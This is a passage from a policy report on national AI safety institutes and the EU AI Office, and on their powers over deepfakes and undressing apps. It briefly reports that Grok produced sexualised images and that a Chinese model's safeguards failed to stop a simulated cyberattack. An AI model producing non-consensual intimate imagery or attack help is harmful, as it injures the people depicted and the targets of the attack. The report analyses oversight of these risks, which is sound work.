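By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. The agreements are meant to encourage "voluntary product improvements", and NIST does not mention any duty to delay a launch or correct a fault. It describes the subject as national security throughout.

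The Commerce Department's page announcing the agreements did not stay up long. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that it was gone on 11 May, and the link later led to CAISI's site. The missing page does not show that anyone cancelled the agreements, and NIST has the text under its own name.

### The order of June 2026 and the pause on publication

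Four weeks after the announcement, Trump signed an executive order that put other agencies in charge of an important part of the testing. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The lead agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, among other officials.

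The order cannot be read as creating a compulsory licence for new models. Its scheme would also not cover most tools for making fake pictures and voices, however convincing their output, because the only criterion for covering a model is its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

Trump did include a section on criminals, which tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers or to commit another crime during such a break-in. The laws it cites include those on identity fraud and wire fraud. This priority would cover a gang that hacks a bank and then imitates its staff, but not someone who rings a pensioner with a cloned voice without hacking anything, though that would still be illegal.

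A week later, on 9 June, Amrith Ramkumar reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that the White House was reining in CAISI. According to Gizmodo's summary of the report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the administration put the order into effect. The *Journal* relied on unnamed sources, who expected CAISI to keep testing models internally. Some officials apparently thought the order gave work CAISI was already doing to a new group.

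A pause on publication is serious for a body that cannot compel anyone, because a company can ignore a private warning that its safeguard is weak. A public warning may lead customers to go elsewhere and a regulator with enforcement powers to open a case. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser in *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026) to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers and warn American businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

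CAISI published again within weeks. In NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published on 17 July, it judged that the Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Six days later, it and AISI published a joint review of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting a simulated attack on a company network. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

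NIST's publication list shows a later item on a third Chinese model, GLM-5.3, and one on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing. In November CAISI also asked for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using AI (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). Since June the list has not included a review of any American model, though American models appear in the reviews of Chinese models, only for comparison.

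ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November, repeats a widespread claim that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". That claim is therefore too broad, as the centre has evidently published some. A pause that applies in practice only to American models would fit the record better, though no official seems to have described it that way or announced its end. The pause may also have changed less than the headlines suggested, because the public reviews that Budd praised in June, from before the pause, were of Chinese models from DeepSeek, and most of CAISI's 40 or more evaluations had never become public.

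The same report raises doubts about CAISI's independence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees might soften findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Its leadership has also been unstable. One director lasted only days in April, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was running it as acting director in November.

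Outsiders also cannot learn much from the new voluntary framework. The White House declared it final on 3 August without releasing the document, the measures testers would use or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

### An image model that undresses people

Suppose a company launches an image editor that turns a photograph of any clothed person into a convincing nude, and users soon try it on colleagues and classmates.

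Either institute could ask the company for access, an account of its safeguards and a description of its training data, but the company could refuse. CAISI would have an advantage if the developer were one of the five with which it has agreements. One of the five is xAI. Users had asked its chatbot, Grok, for pictures of this kind a few months before xAI signed. A small firm that sells only an undressing app would gain little by cooperating with either institute. If the model were open-weight, both institutes could simply download it.

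AISI could reasonably claim that testing the editor is part of its job. Its staff might upload photographs of consenting adults, ask for nude versions in various ways and count the refusals. Kyle's letter does not mention intimate images of adults, but sharing such images without consent is a crime in England and Wales, so this testing could fall within the criminal misuse team's remit. Sexual images of children are clearly within that remit, but testing whether the editor will produce them is much harder because the output would be illegal to make.

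CAISI would first have to explain how the image editor relates to national security. It might be able to do so for a fake nude of a general, which a foreign agent could use for blackmail, but hardly for one of a fifteen-year-old's classmate. CAISI has the technical skill to run the test. In its review of GLM-5.2, it compared how many sensitive biological questions the safeguards blocked, and the same method would work with requests to undress someone. The testers would need the version on sale, with its safeguards switched on. The models without safeguards that developers supply would be of little use, because image models are already known to be able to draw naked bodies.

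If AISI found that the editor complied nine times out of ten, it could publish the figure, but it would have to be careful about the details. A report that named a working tool and explained how to get past its filters would also be a guide for abusers. CAISI could give the same result to the developer in confidence. Publishing it would conflict with the reported pause if the company were American. If the company were Chinese, CAISI might well publish a review, but its reviews of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 covered subjects such as hacking and biology, not sexual images.

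Neither institute could make the company repair the editor, withdraw it or tell the victims. AISI could take its findings to the Home Office, or to Ofcom if the service came under British online safety law. CAISI could pass its findings to other federal agencies, but its usual partners on the TRAINS taskforce had joined the taskforce to deal with weapons and cyberattacks.

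## Mandates in Canada, Australia, France, Japan, Korea, Singapore and Kenya

The Network's other seven national members house their institutes in different kinds of organisations, including a telecommunications laboratory, a university centre and a government ministry. Like AISI and CAISI, these institutes deal mainly with developers and other researchers, and they produce tests, studies and advice. None can fine a company or order it to remove a fake picture. Singapore's comes closest, because the agency that runs its policy work is also the country's online safety regulator.

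The last column of the table lists the main authorities that can act on harmful content, whether or not AI made it.

| Member | Host | Legal basis | Stated work on generated content | Who can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Industry department | Government decision | Co-led the joint research agenda | eSafety Commissioner, police |
| Canada | Innovation ministry | Government decision | Co-led the agenda; funds tools for courts | Police, privacy commissioner |
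| France | Four existing bodies, steered by the defence secretariat and the economy ministry | Government decision | Supports the agenda | Media and privacy regulators, police |
| Japan | Public IT agency | Government decision | Misinformation is one heading in its testing guide | Police, ministries |
| Kenya | No institute when it joined | Government membership | Supports the agenda | Police, data protection commissioner |
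| Korea | Public research laboratory | AI Basic Act, Article 12 | Deepfake detection | Science ministry for labels; police and other regulators |
| Singapore | University centre, with a government agency | Government designation | "Content assurance" at first; not among current work areas | Online safety, police and election authorities |

Japan set up its institute inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. One of the ten headings in the institute's guide to testing AI systems is preventing misinformation and manipulation. The guide therefore treats generated content as a possible fault of the system being tested, and does not cover tracing fakes already in circulation.

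Kenya joined the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024 without having an institute, and UK AISI still counted it as a member in 2026. A 2018 cybercrime law allows Kenyan police to prosecute people who distribute someone else's intimate images, whether or not the country has an institute.

### Korea's laboratory

The Korean institute opened in November 2024 as part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a public laboratory. ETRI lists it alongside its research divisions. A month later, parliament passed the AI Basic Act, which gave the institute a statutory basis. The OECD describes the institute as a specialised body that protects people's lives, bodies and property from AI risks.

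The Korean institute has a very broad purpose, but its tasks under the Act are research, analysis and cooperation. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, recommends amending Article 12 to authorise the institute to evaluate AI systems after release.

Deepfakes were an urgent subject in Korea when the institute opened. Earlier that year, Telegram users had generated sexual images, mostly of underage girls (Lee, 2026, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*). The institute's first director said at the launch that the next year's budget already included money for deepfake countermeasures and that the institute would run safety evaluations on them (The Asia Business Daily, *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*).

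The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Research* lists deepfake detection together with defence against cyberattacks. The Asia Business Daily reported that institute staff demonstrated their detection technology to the deputy prime minister in October 2025.

But the institute is one of many Korean bodies working on the problem. The science ministry formed a working group on deepfake research that also includes the gender equality ministry, the broadcasting regulator, the police, the National Forensic Service and the internet companies Kakao and Naver. It meets every six months to work out what technology its members need. DigitalToday reports that the ministry is also starting a separate project on deepfake crime, with a budget of 30 billion won (about $20 million) to spend by 2030. That is almost three times what Korea pledged to the Network's research. The ministry will run it with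 its research funding agency, not with the institute.

Other bodies also built the detectors that Korean officials are known to use. For the 2025 presidential election, the election commission adopted Aegis, a model the forensic service had developed with another research institute (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's election watchdog introduces AI solution to detect deepfake videos* (2025)). In June 2026 the interior ministry agreed to share a different model, also developed with the forensic service, with the agencies that help victims of sexual deepfakes, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Use 'AI Deepfake Analysis Model' to Respond to Sexual Crimes*. The privacy regulator has also funded detection, according to Biometric Update's *South Korea data regulator funds deepfake detection, investigates DeepSeek*.

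The institute's research may well reach these agencies through the working group, but an official with a suspicious video would have good reason to call the forensic service first.

### Who enforces Korea's labels

The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies that provide generative AI to tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI, and to mark what the AI produces. The rules for marking depend on where the content goes:

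- If it stays inside the service, as in a chatbot conversation, a logo or notice on the screen is enough.
- If a user can download or share it, the company must add a mark that people can see or hear, or a machine-readable mark accompanied by at least one visible or audible notice.
- If it is a picture, video or sound that people could easily mistake for the real thing, people must be able to recognise the mark without a detector. Companies may label artistic works in a way that does not spoil them.

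The duty falls on the company that supplies the tool. Someone who uses a voice generator and removes the spoken notice before calling a victim does not break this law, though the fraud is still a crime. The science ministry also interprets the Act as excluding businesses that only publish content they made with AI. This leaves out most advertisers, which may partly explain why the government planned a separate rule. OECD's *South Korea Imposes Labeling Rules on AI-Generated Deceptive Ads* (2025) describes a plan to require labels on all AI-generated advertisements from 2026, after a wave of deepfakes in which experts and celebrities appeared to recommend products.

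The science ministry enforces the Act. It can investigate companies, order them to correct a violation and fine them up to 30 million won, or about $20,000. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists three grounds for a fine: failing to give users advance notice, failing to appoint a local representative where the Act requires one, and disobeying a corrective order. A missing label on a finished picture is not one of these grounds, so the ministry could apparently fine a company for it only if the company refused an order to add the label.

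According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least the first year, except in cases of serious social harm such as deaths or human rights violations. Lee considers the maximum fine too small to matter to most medium-sized and large companies. She also points out that the Act does little for victims of sexual deepfakes, since it requires at most a label on the picture. Other Korean laws ban election deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote and make it a crime to view sexual ones.

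The Korean institute has almost no part in any of this. When the ministry divided the guidelines for the Act, it assigned labelling to the Telecommunications Technology Association, a standards body, and gave the institute the guideline on safety duties for systems trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. No Korean model had reached that threshold by early 2026, and a tool for making fake nudes needs only a tiny fraction of that computation. The institute's formal role in the Act therefore hardly overlaps with its research on deepfakes.

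ITIF would have dropped the size threshold and the compulsory labels. It wanted the government to promote voluntary standards for provenance data and to write targeted rules for harms such as online harassment. Targeted rules would suit intimate imagery better, because the makers of undressing apps have no reason to adopt a voluntary standard.

### Singapore's institute and its regulators

Two organisations make up the Singapore AI Safety Institute. The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University does the technical work. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which the institute calls its "overall government agency", develops basic policy and represents the institute abroad. IMDA and the National Research Foundation fund the centre through a S$50 million grant that began in 2022.

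IMDA's *Online Safety Assessment Report 2025* describes the agency as Singapore's online safety regulator and grades six social media services on how they protect users from harmful content. So the agency that speaks for the institute at Network meetings also has the power to give orders to Facebook and TikTok, which the university researchers lack.

It shares the enforcement work with several other authorities, as Koh (2026), in *OSRA, OCHA, POHA*, explains:

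- IMDA can order social media services to remove the worst material, including child sexual exploitation. A service that refuses risks a fine of up to S$1 million or a block in Singapore.
- The Online Safety Commission, which opened on 29 June 2026, acts on reports from victims. It can order the person who posted the content, the administrator of a group or the platform to stop the harm.
- Under the Online Criminal Harms Act, the government can issue orders about online activity that it reasonably suspects is connected with certain crimes. For scams it can act earlier, on a suspicion that someone is preparing one.
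- During elections, the returning officer, who runs the vote, can order people and platforms to take down fakes of candidates.

Singapore's Online Safety Commission has the strongest tools for helping individual victims. Ignoring its orders is a crime, and the commission can help victims who intend to sue find out who harmed them. If a claim over intimate images succeeds, the court must award at least S$5,000 for each image, according to the Ministry of Law's *The Online Safety Commission Begins Operations on 29 June 2026* (2026).

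It began with five kinds of harm, including intimate image abuse and image-based child abuse. Eight more were to follow in stages, including "inauthentic material abuse", the law's name for deepfake abuse. A student whose classmates share a fake nude of them could probably report it as intimate image abuse from the first day, but a student shown confessing to theft in a fake video would probably have to wait until deepfake abuse was added or use an older law.

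The election rule is narrower but simple to apply. It bans online election advertising that realistically shows a candidate saying or doing something they did not say or do, from the start of the official election period until polls close. According to the digital ministry (MDDI)'s *New Legal Measures to Uphold Integrity of Online Advertising During Elections* (2024), the ban covers ordinary editing and dubbing as well as AI. The returning officer therefore does not need to establish how the video was made. The candidate can declare that it is false, but risks losing the election if they lie in that declaration. Platforms that disobey can be fined up to S$1 million (Baker McKenzie's *Singapore ban on the publication, boosting, sharing and reposting of deepfake content*).

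All of these authorities can act without waiting for the institute to test a model. The institute could contribute more on labelling, which Singapore had not made compulsory by August 2026. MDDI (2026) told Parliament that it was watching how watermarks and provenance data developed and would consider requiring them. Whether they are ready is the kind of technical question a safety institute is meant to answer.

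The Digital Trust Centre listed "Content Assurance" among the four initial areas of interest for Singapore's AI safety institute, but the current description of the institute's work does not mention it. Staff now test AI systems in different languages and cultures, study the risks of AI agents and examine social effects such as emotional dependence on chatbots. According to GovInsider's *Singapore launches Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety (CATOS)*, a separate centre at A*STAR, Singapore's main public research agency, develops technology against online harms, including deepfakes.

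The digital ministry also promised in 2024 that IMDA would write a code requiring social media services to counter manipulated content. In its August 2026 answer, the ministry cited only IMDA's two general codes, on social media and app stores. These cover harmful content made with AI, but neither is the specific code the ministry described in 2024.

### France's four partners

The French government announced its national institute for AI evaluation and security (INESIA) in January 2025, shortly before the AI Action Summit in Paris. It did not create a new legal entity. Instead, four existing bodies work together under INESIA's name:

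- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science
- LNE, a public laboratory that tests and certifies products
- PEReN, a government unit that analyses digital platforms for regulators

The economy ministry's enterprise directorate steers INESIA's partners together with the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which coordinates security policy for the prime minister. Each partner keeps the powers it already had. INESIA can bring a cybersecurity specialist and a testing laboratory into the same project, but it cannot order a company to hand over a model.

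INESIA has good connections with regulators through PEReN, which exists to help them, and ANSSI, whose *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026) includes the privacy and competition authorities among the institutions around the agency. If INESIA found that a French image service had a weak safeguard, it could easily contact a regulator with enforcement powers.

Detecting political fakes is mainly the job of another service, VIGINUM, which watches for foreign interference online. VIGINUM is part of SGDSN but is not one of INESIA's four partners. At a hearing at the Assemblée nationale (2026), SGDSN listed INESIA's first roadmap separately from a new national strategy against information manipulation. SGDSN's *Stratégie nationale de lutte contre les manipulations de l'information* relies on VIGINUM to analyse manipulation campaigns, and SGDSN coordinates the response.

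In France, *Défis et opportunités de l’intelligence artificielle dans la lutte contre les manipulations* warns that a flood of generated content will make it harder to tell real from fake and could alter how citizens perceive reality. A report from the Assemblée nationale argues that the bodies that detect AI-enabled threats need more support.

INESIA's role in detection is much less clear than VIGINUM's. LNE would be well suited to testing whether a detector works, and VIGINUM could then use the detector on real campaigns. But the national strategy targets manipulation from abroad, so it would not cover a French teenager using an undressing app or a fraudster in Lyon using a cloned voice.

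INESIA's 2026 essay for the Network, which was about evaluation in general, advised evaluators with limited resources to establish first what decision their work will inform, for whom, and which results would change it. This advice is useful for generated content because a test of an image generator is more likely to matter if a regulator is already deciding whether to investigate the company.

### What Australia and Canada could do at home

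Leading the joint research agenda gave neither Australia nor Canada any power over generated content. Their ability to act on it at home depended on other authorities, and Australia was much better equipped to do so.

Australia had no institute when the agenda came out in July 2025, and the government did not announce one until that November. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources represented the country in the Network. For the Network's joint tests of AI agents that year, the department drew much of its technical expertise from CSIRO, a university, a research institute and a security company.

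In Australia, power over content belongs to the eSafety Commissioner, an independent regulator that can order the removal of intimate images and take offenders to court. The commissioner can also open an investigation without a complaint. Squire Patton Boggs' *Singapore's Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Bill* contrasts this with the Singaporean bill, under which the new commissioner could act only on a report. An institute's tests may reveal that an app makes fake nude images of people before any victim knows about it. In Australia, the testers could take that result to the commissioner, who could investigate immediately.

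Canada had no such regulator at the time. A bill to create a Digital Safety Commission had lapsed in January 2025, when the government suspended Parliament. Police could still prosecute crimes and the privacy commissioner could investigate the use of personal data, but no federal body had general responsibility for how platforms handled harmful content. The Canadian institute, which opened in November 2024 inside the innovation ministry, could not take on that responsibility.

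Its project on generated evidence in court is a sensible choice in these circumstances, because a judge has to decide whether a recording is genuine even if no regulator supervises the website it came from. The project also deals with one of the agenda's concerns, that people struggle to interpret the results of detection tools.

In its essay for the Network, the Canadian institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about their methods but withhold details that could help someone bypass a model's safeguards. A public report on an undressing app would need the same caution.

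### Whether the host makes a difference

An institute's host is a poor predictor of its work on generated content. The Korean and Singaporean institutes both do their technical work in research organisations, but one studies deepfake detection and the other no longer lists the subject. Australia and Canada, which both placed the work in a ministry, led the joint agenda. A French security body that is very concerned about fakes helps to steer France's institute, but it has given the main responsibility for fakes to a different service.

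Local events and existing institutions may explain more of the differences between the institutes. Korea had a national scandal over sexual deepfakes in the year it founded its institute, and money was available for countermeasures. Singapore and France already had other centres working on false content, so their institutes had less reason to work on it. This explanation is incomplete too, because Korea also had several bodies building detectors and its institute joined them anyway. Any pattern is tentative, since there are only seven members to compare and Kenya had no institute at the start.

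The host institution probably matters more for how findings are used. In Singapore, IMDA could use the university centre's findings when it next revises its rules for platforms. Korean researchers answer to the ministry that enforces the labelling law, although someone else wrote the guideline on labels. In France, a finding about a foreign propaganda campaign would obviously go to SGDSN, but one about an undressing app would have to go to a regulator or the police before anyone could act on it.

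## The European AI Office, a Network member with legal powers

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive branch, so the same body can test a model and penalise the company behind it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the Office, has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models (also called foundation models), restrict their sale and fine their providers.

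The AI Office has only partial control over generated content. The AI Act's rules on content labels and undressing apps apply to finished products, not to the models inside them, and national authorities supervise most of those products.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment came into force on 27 July, six days before much of the Act began to apply. It postponed one labelling duty for some companies and added the ban on undressing apps, so older guides to the Act are often wrong on both points.

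### What the AI Office can do to a model developer

Unlike AISI and CAISI, the Commission can penalise a developer that refuses access for an evaluation. The fine can reach €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists the other grounds for a fine, which include supplying misleading information and breaking the rules for models.

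Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may also "request" that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although the Act calls this a request, a provider can be fined for ignoring it. The AI Office may talk to the provider first, and the provider can offer commitments, so most disputes will probably end in negotiation.

How useful these powers are for generated content depends on the duties they enforce. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. The Commission's examples are weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful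 manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

Harmful manipulation could cover a model that is very good at producing political fakes, and sexual deepfakes plainly threaten people's rights. But the duty concerns large-scale harm, and a small model trained only to undress people in images would hardly count as general-purpose. The training summary partly addresses the problem Full Fact raised about Britain, that nobody would be examining companies' data, but it may not reveal how much nudity the data contained.

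### The rules for finished products

The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a product such as a chatbot or photo editor with one or more models inside it. The company that develops a system and puts it on the market is its provider. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system for more than private purposes, such as an advertising agency that makes a video with someone else's app.

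| Rule | Who must comply | From | What compliance requires | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking outputs | Providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before 2 August | A machine-readable mark that lets software detect the output as AI-made | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Disclosing deepfakes | Deployers | 2 August 2026 | Telling people that AI generated or altered the content | €15 million or 3% |
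| Disclosing AI text on matters of public interest | Deployers who publish it | 2 August 2026 | Telling readers, unless a human has reviewed the text or an editor controls it | €15 million or 3% |
| Ban on non-consensual intimate imagery | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2026 | Providers: adequate safeguards, or proof of consent if the system is for making such images. Deployers: not using a system for this purpose | €35 million or 7% |
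| Ban on CSAM | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2026 | As above, except that consent is irrelevant | €35 million or 7% |

A large company can be fined up to the higher of the two amounts. Sorena's *Penalties and fines* explains that the limit for small and medium-sized firms is the lower amount. A firm that earns €2 million a year from an undressing app could therefore be fined at most €140,000, not €35 million. An order to take the app off the market would probably hurt the firm more than the fine.

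National authorities enforce all five rules, except where a system falls to the AI Office or an EU institution is using it.

### Marking and disclosure

The first two duties both involve revealing that AI made something, but to different audiences. The provider's mark is for software to read and may go unnoticed by viewers, while the deployer's disclosure is for the viewers themselves. An agency that posts a deepfake must therefore tell viewers what it is, even if the app has already embedded a perfect watermark.

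The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* excludes source code and short sequences of numbers, symbols or letters from the marking duty. Article 50 also requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, such as a chatbot. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the rules, adds that AI agents must disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting.

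Deployers have their own exceptions. The European Commission's *Article 50* exempts uses that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime. If a work is obviously satirical or artistic, the deployer must still disclose the deepfake but can do so in a way that does not spoil the work. A comedy programme could presumably do this in its credits.

The deployer duties do not apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The Commission interpreted this exception narrowly in its draft guidelines of May 2026, so someone who publicly posts a deepfake of a mayor could not rely on it. That makes sense, since political fakes often come from private accounts.

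The Omnibus gave extra time only for marking. A company whose image generator was already on sale in July 2026 had until 2 December to start adding hidden marks to its output. An advertiser using the same generator had to disclose deepfakes from 2 August, even if the images did not yet carry a mark.

Unlike South Korea's labelling law, the European rules bind the advertiser as well as the company that supplies the tool, and their maximum fines are far higher.

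### What the code of practice is worth

The terms "machine-readable" and "detectable" can be interpreted in many ways, so the Commission arranged for a more detailed code of practice. It published the final version on 10 June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The code is voluntary, and the first list of signatories included more than 180 organisations.

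Signatories that provide generative AI agree to use several layers of machine-readable marking, and deployers agree to label deepfakes and certain kinds of text, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Several layers are safer than one because an edit that destroys one mark may leave another intact.

The benefit to a company of signing is less clear. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate for demonstrating compliance. The law firm thinks this gives companies considerably more certainty. However, the Digital Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and specifically denies them a "presumption of conformity", so an authority does not have to assume that a signatory has obeyed the law.

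A company that follows the code has good evidence in its favour, but signing would not protect it if its marks did not work. A company that stays out can use other methods but will have to explain them itself. If the Commission finds the code inadequate, it may replace it with common rules that bind everyone.

The Commission published its final guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July, only 13 days before the duties began. Faegre Drinker expects national authorities to use the guidelines as their main reference.

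### The ban on undressing apps

Before the Omnibus, EU law dealt with sexual deepfakes only indirectly, through rules on privacy and transparency. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who co-led its work on the amendment, told Euronews (2026) that there was a perceived "lacuna in the law" and that the Omnibus was an opportunity to fill it. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

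The prohibition covers realistic images, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A provider can break it in two ways.

The simpler way is to sell a system whose purpose is to make such material. Someone could still offer an app that generates nude pictures of consenting adults, but would need a reliable way to collect and prove their consent. Having the user tick a box on the other person's behalf would presumably not be enough.

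The other way concerns ordinary image editors and chatbots. Their providers break the ban if both of these conditions hold:

- The system's design or abilities make the forbidden output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, without significant technical modification.
- The provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent that output reliably and to correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

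The Digital Omnibus gives examples of suitable measures, including removing material from training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of abuse. Regulators are to compare a provider's measures with the state of the art and judge whether they demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. An image editor that undresses people nine times out of ten would clearly fail that test. One that does so only after a specialist has retrained the model might pass, because retraining is a significant modification.

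This gives an AI safety institute's results a legal use they lack in most countries. A refusal rate is evidence of whether an output is reproducible, and a comparison between rival editors would show the state of the art. The ban also lets testers check whether a system produces CSAM, but only where national law allows it.

The ban does not cover some distressing pictures, such as a realistic fake of a colleague in underwear, if the picture hides the intimate parts and shows nothing sexually explicit. It also excludes cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, and edits to an existing nude that do not increase the exposure, such as changing the background.

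Deployers break the ban only if they use a system in order to make the forbidden material. An agency that accidentally generates a nude while editing a swimwear advertisement does not break it. A pupil who uses an app at home to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph may not break it either, because the Act has an exception for purely personal use. The app's maker would still be liable, and the ban does not prevent prosecution of the pupil under national criminal law.

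Companies also have to comply before they know how the Commission will interpret some of these terms, so a developer must judge for itself whether its filters are "reasonable and adequate". Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines as the ban began, with a deadline of 8 January 2027.

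### Three enforcers

Responsibility depends on whether the problem lies in a model, a product or a platform:

- **The AI Office** supervises general-purpose models and their providers. National authorities have no power over them.
- **National market surveillance authorities**, which check that products on sale follow EU rules, supervise most AI systems. They also supervise most deployers.
- **The Commission, under the Digital Services Act (DSA)**, supervises very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the risks their services create, reduce them and undergo audits.

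The AI Office and the DSA's enforcers both belong to the Commission, but they apply different laws. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office exclusive charge of two groups of AI systems. The first group is systems built on a general-purpose model that the same provider, or another company in its corporate group, developed. Exceptions to this group include certain systems provided by police forces and financial institutions. The second group is systems that are, or are built into, very large platforms or search engines.

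So a developer's own chatbot comes under the AI Office, while a small firm's app that runs on the same model comes under a national authority. Grok, the chatbot built into X, would also come under the AI Office. But the Commission had already begun investigating X under the Digital Services Act over Grok's sexualised images, according to iKNOW Politics' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*.

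For the systems it oversees, the AI Office may send officials into a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, seal its offices during an inspection and order it to explain how a system works. A company that refuses may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day it does so. The AI Office must also publish its decisions on breaches, naming the company and any penalty, while CAISI has no comparable duty.

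National authorities are likely to be the weaker part of the arrangement. One country's communications regulator told Tech Policy Press in June 2026 that the division of work with the AI Office was "not yet fully defined" (*EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*). The Omnibus has since settled much of that on paper, but when enforcement began in August, the European Commission was still reminding governments that it would depend on them to designate their authorities properly and give them enough resources. National authorities would normally handle a case against an undressing app from a small independent firm, so victims may be treated quite differently from one country to another.

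A national authority that has suspicions about a system the AI Office oversees can ask the Office to act. The Office has up to four months to say whether it will, before any investigation has to begin.

### One unmarked deepfake

Suppose a small Portuguese company sells a video app that runs on a model from a large American developer. In January 2027 an advertising agency in Lisbon uses the app to make a video of a well-known doctor recommending a slimming pill. The doctor has never heard of the pill. The app adds no mark, the agency adds no label, and the video gets a million views on a very large platform.

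The app company has broken the marking rule, whether it launched the app before or after August 2026, because both deadlines have passed. The Portuguese market surveillance authority is responsible for enforcement because the app and the model come from unrelated companies. If the app company has a turnover of €4 million, its maximum fine is €120,000.

The agency has broken a separate rule by failing to disclose that the video is a deepfake. It is responsible for the missing label and the app company for the missing mark, so the Portuguese authority could pursue both over the same video.

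The American developer is not responsible for the missing mark, because the marking duty belongs to whoever provides the finished system. It must give the app company certain documentation about the model, and the AI Office could act if it did not. The law may not help the Portuguese authority get information about the model that it cannot obtain itself. Springlex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems* sets out a procedure for getting such information through the AI Office, but it applies to investigations of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, and a video app would not normally be one. The two authorities could still cooperate informally.

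The platform did not make the video, so it has no duty under Article 50 to mark or disclose it. Under the DSA, the Commission could ask whether the platform had properly assessed and reduced the risks from deepfakes in general. A million views of one false advertisement might be useful evidence, but a case about a platform's whole system for managing risk is a slow way to deal with one video. The platform also has more difficulty identifying the video as AI-generated, because there is no mark for its software to detect.

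If the platform had built the app into its own upload page, the AI Office would replace the Portuguese authority as the app's supervisor. National authorities would still supervise the agency. The DSA's enforcers might then examine the same tool, and the Omnibus requires them to coordinate with the AI Office so that the total fines are proportionate. Information collected under one law can be used as evidence under the other only if the company agrees.

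If the video had shown the doctor naked, a label would not have made it lawful. The agency would have broken the ban by deliberately making the video, and the app company's liability would have depended on its safeguards. If an anonymous fraudster had acted instead of the agency, the fraudster would have had the same duty to disclose the deepfake, but no authority could have enforced that duty without first identifying the fraudster.

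AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence*, written while the EU was still discussing the amendment, argued that European and national rules were poorly coordinated and left gaps. The ban has since filled one of the largest gaps, but the doctor in this case would still have to work out where to complain. The AI Office's online complaint tool is for systems that the Office supervises, which do not include this app. A complaint to the Portuguese authority might eventually lead to a fine or an order to change the app, but the AI Act's marking and disclosure rules do not provide for removing copies of the video. To have copies removed, the doctor would have to report the video to the platform or go to court under national law.

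## Testing models for sexual imagery that is illegal to make

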